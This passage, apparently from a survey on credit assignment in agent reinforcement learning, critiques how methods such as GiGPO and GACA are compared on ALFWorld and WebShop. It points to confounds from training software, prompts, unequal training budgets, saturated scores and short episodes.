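Chenchen Zhang finds that few papers on agents share a benchmark, but researchers have tested six methods for finer credit (GiGPO, HGPO, HCAPO, TRIAGE, PROVER and GACA) on both ALFWorld and WebShop, and two others (ETO and iStar) on WebShop. The agents in those tests had at most 7 billion parameters. ProCredit's lead over RLOO and similar methods shrank at larger model sizes, so gains for small models may not carry over to larger ones.

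Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on details other than credit assignment. GiGPO's published result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld was 86.7%. With an updated training framework and a prompt that shows the last four steps, it reached 93.3%, a larger gain than many papers report for a new credit rule. Papers that copy an older baseline score can therefore attribute improvements to their method that came from the software or the prompt. GACA's comparison with GRPO and GiGPO has this problem, and its agent also trained for up to twice as many updates as theirs. GACA's 7-billion-parameter agent scored 98.2%, which leaves little room for improvement. ALFWorld evaluations often use 128 tasks, so one task changes the score by 0.8 points.

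The runs are short as well. ALFWorld allows 50 steps, but GACA's trained agent used about ten on average. WebShop runs usually stop at 15. Coding agents commonly take 40 turns or more, so ALFWorld and WebShop hardly test the prediction that finer credit helps most when decisive steps are rare.
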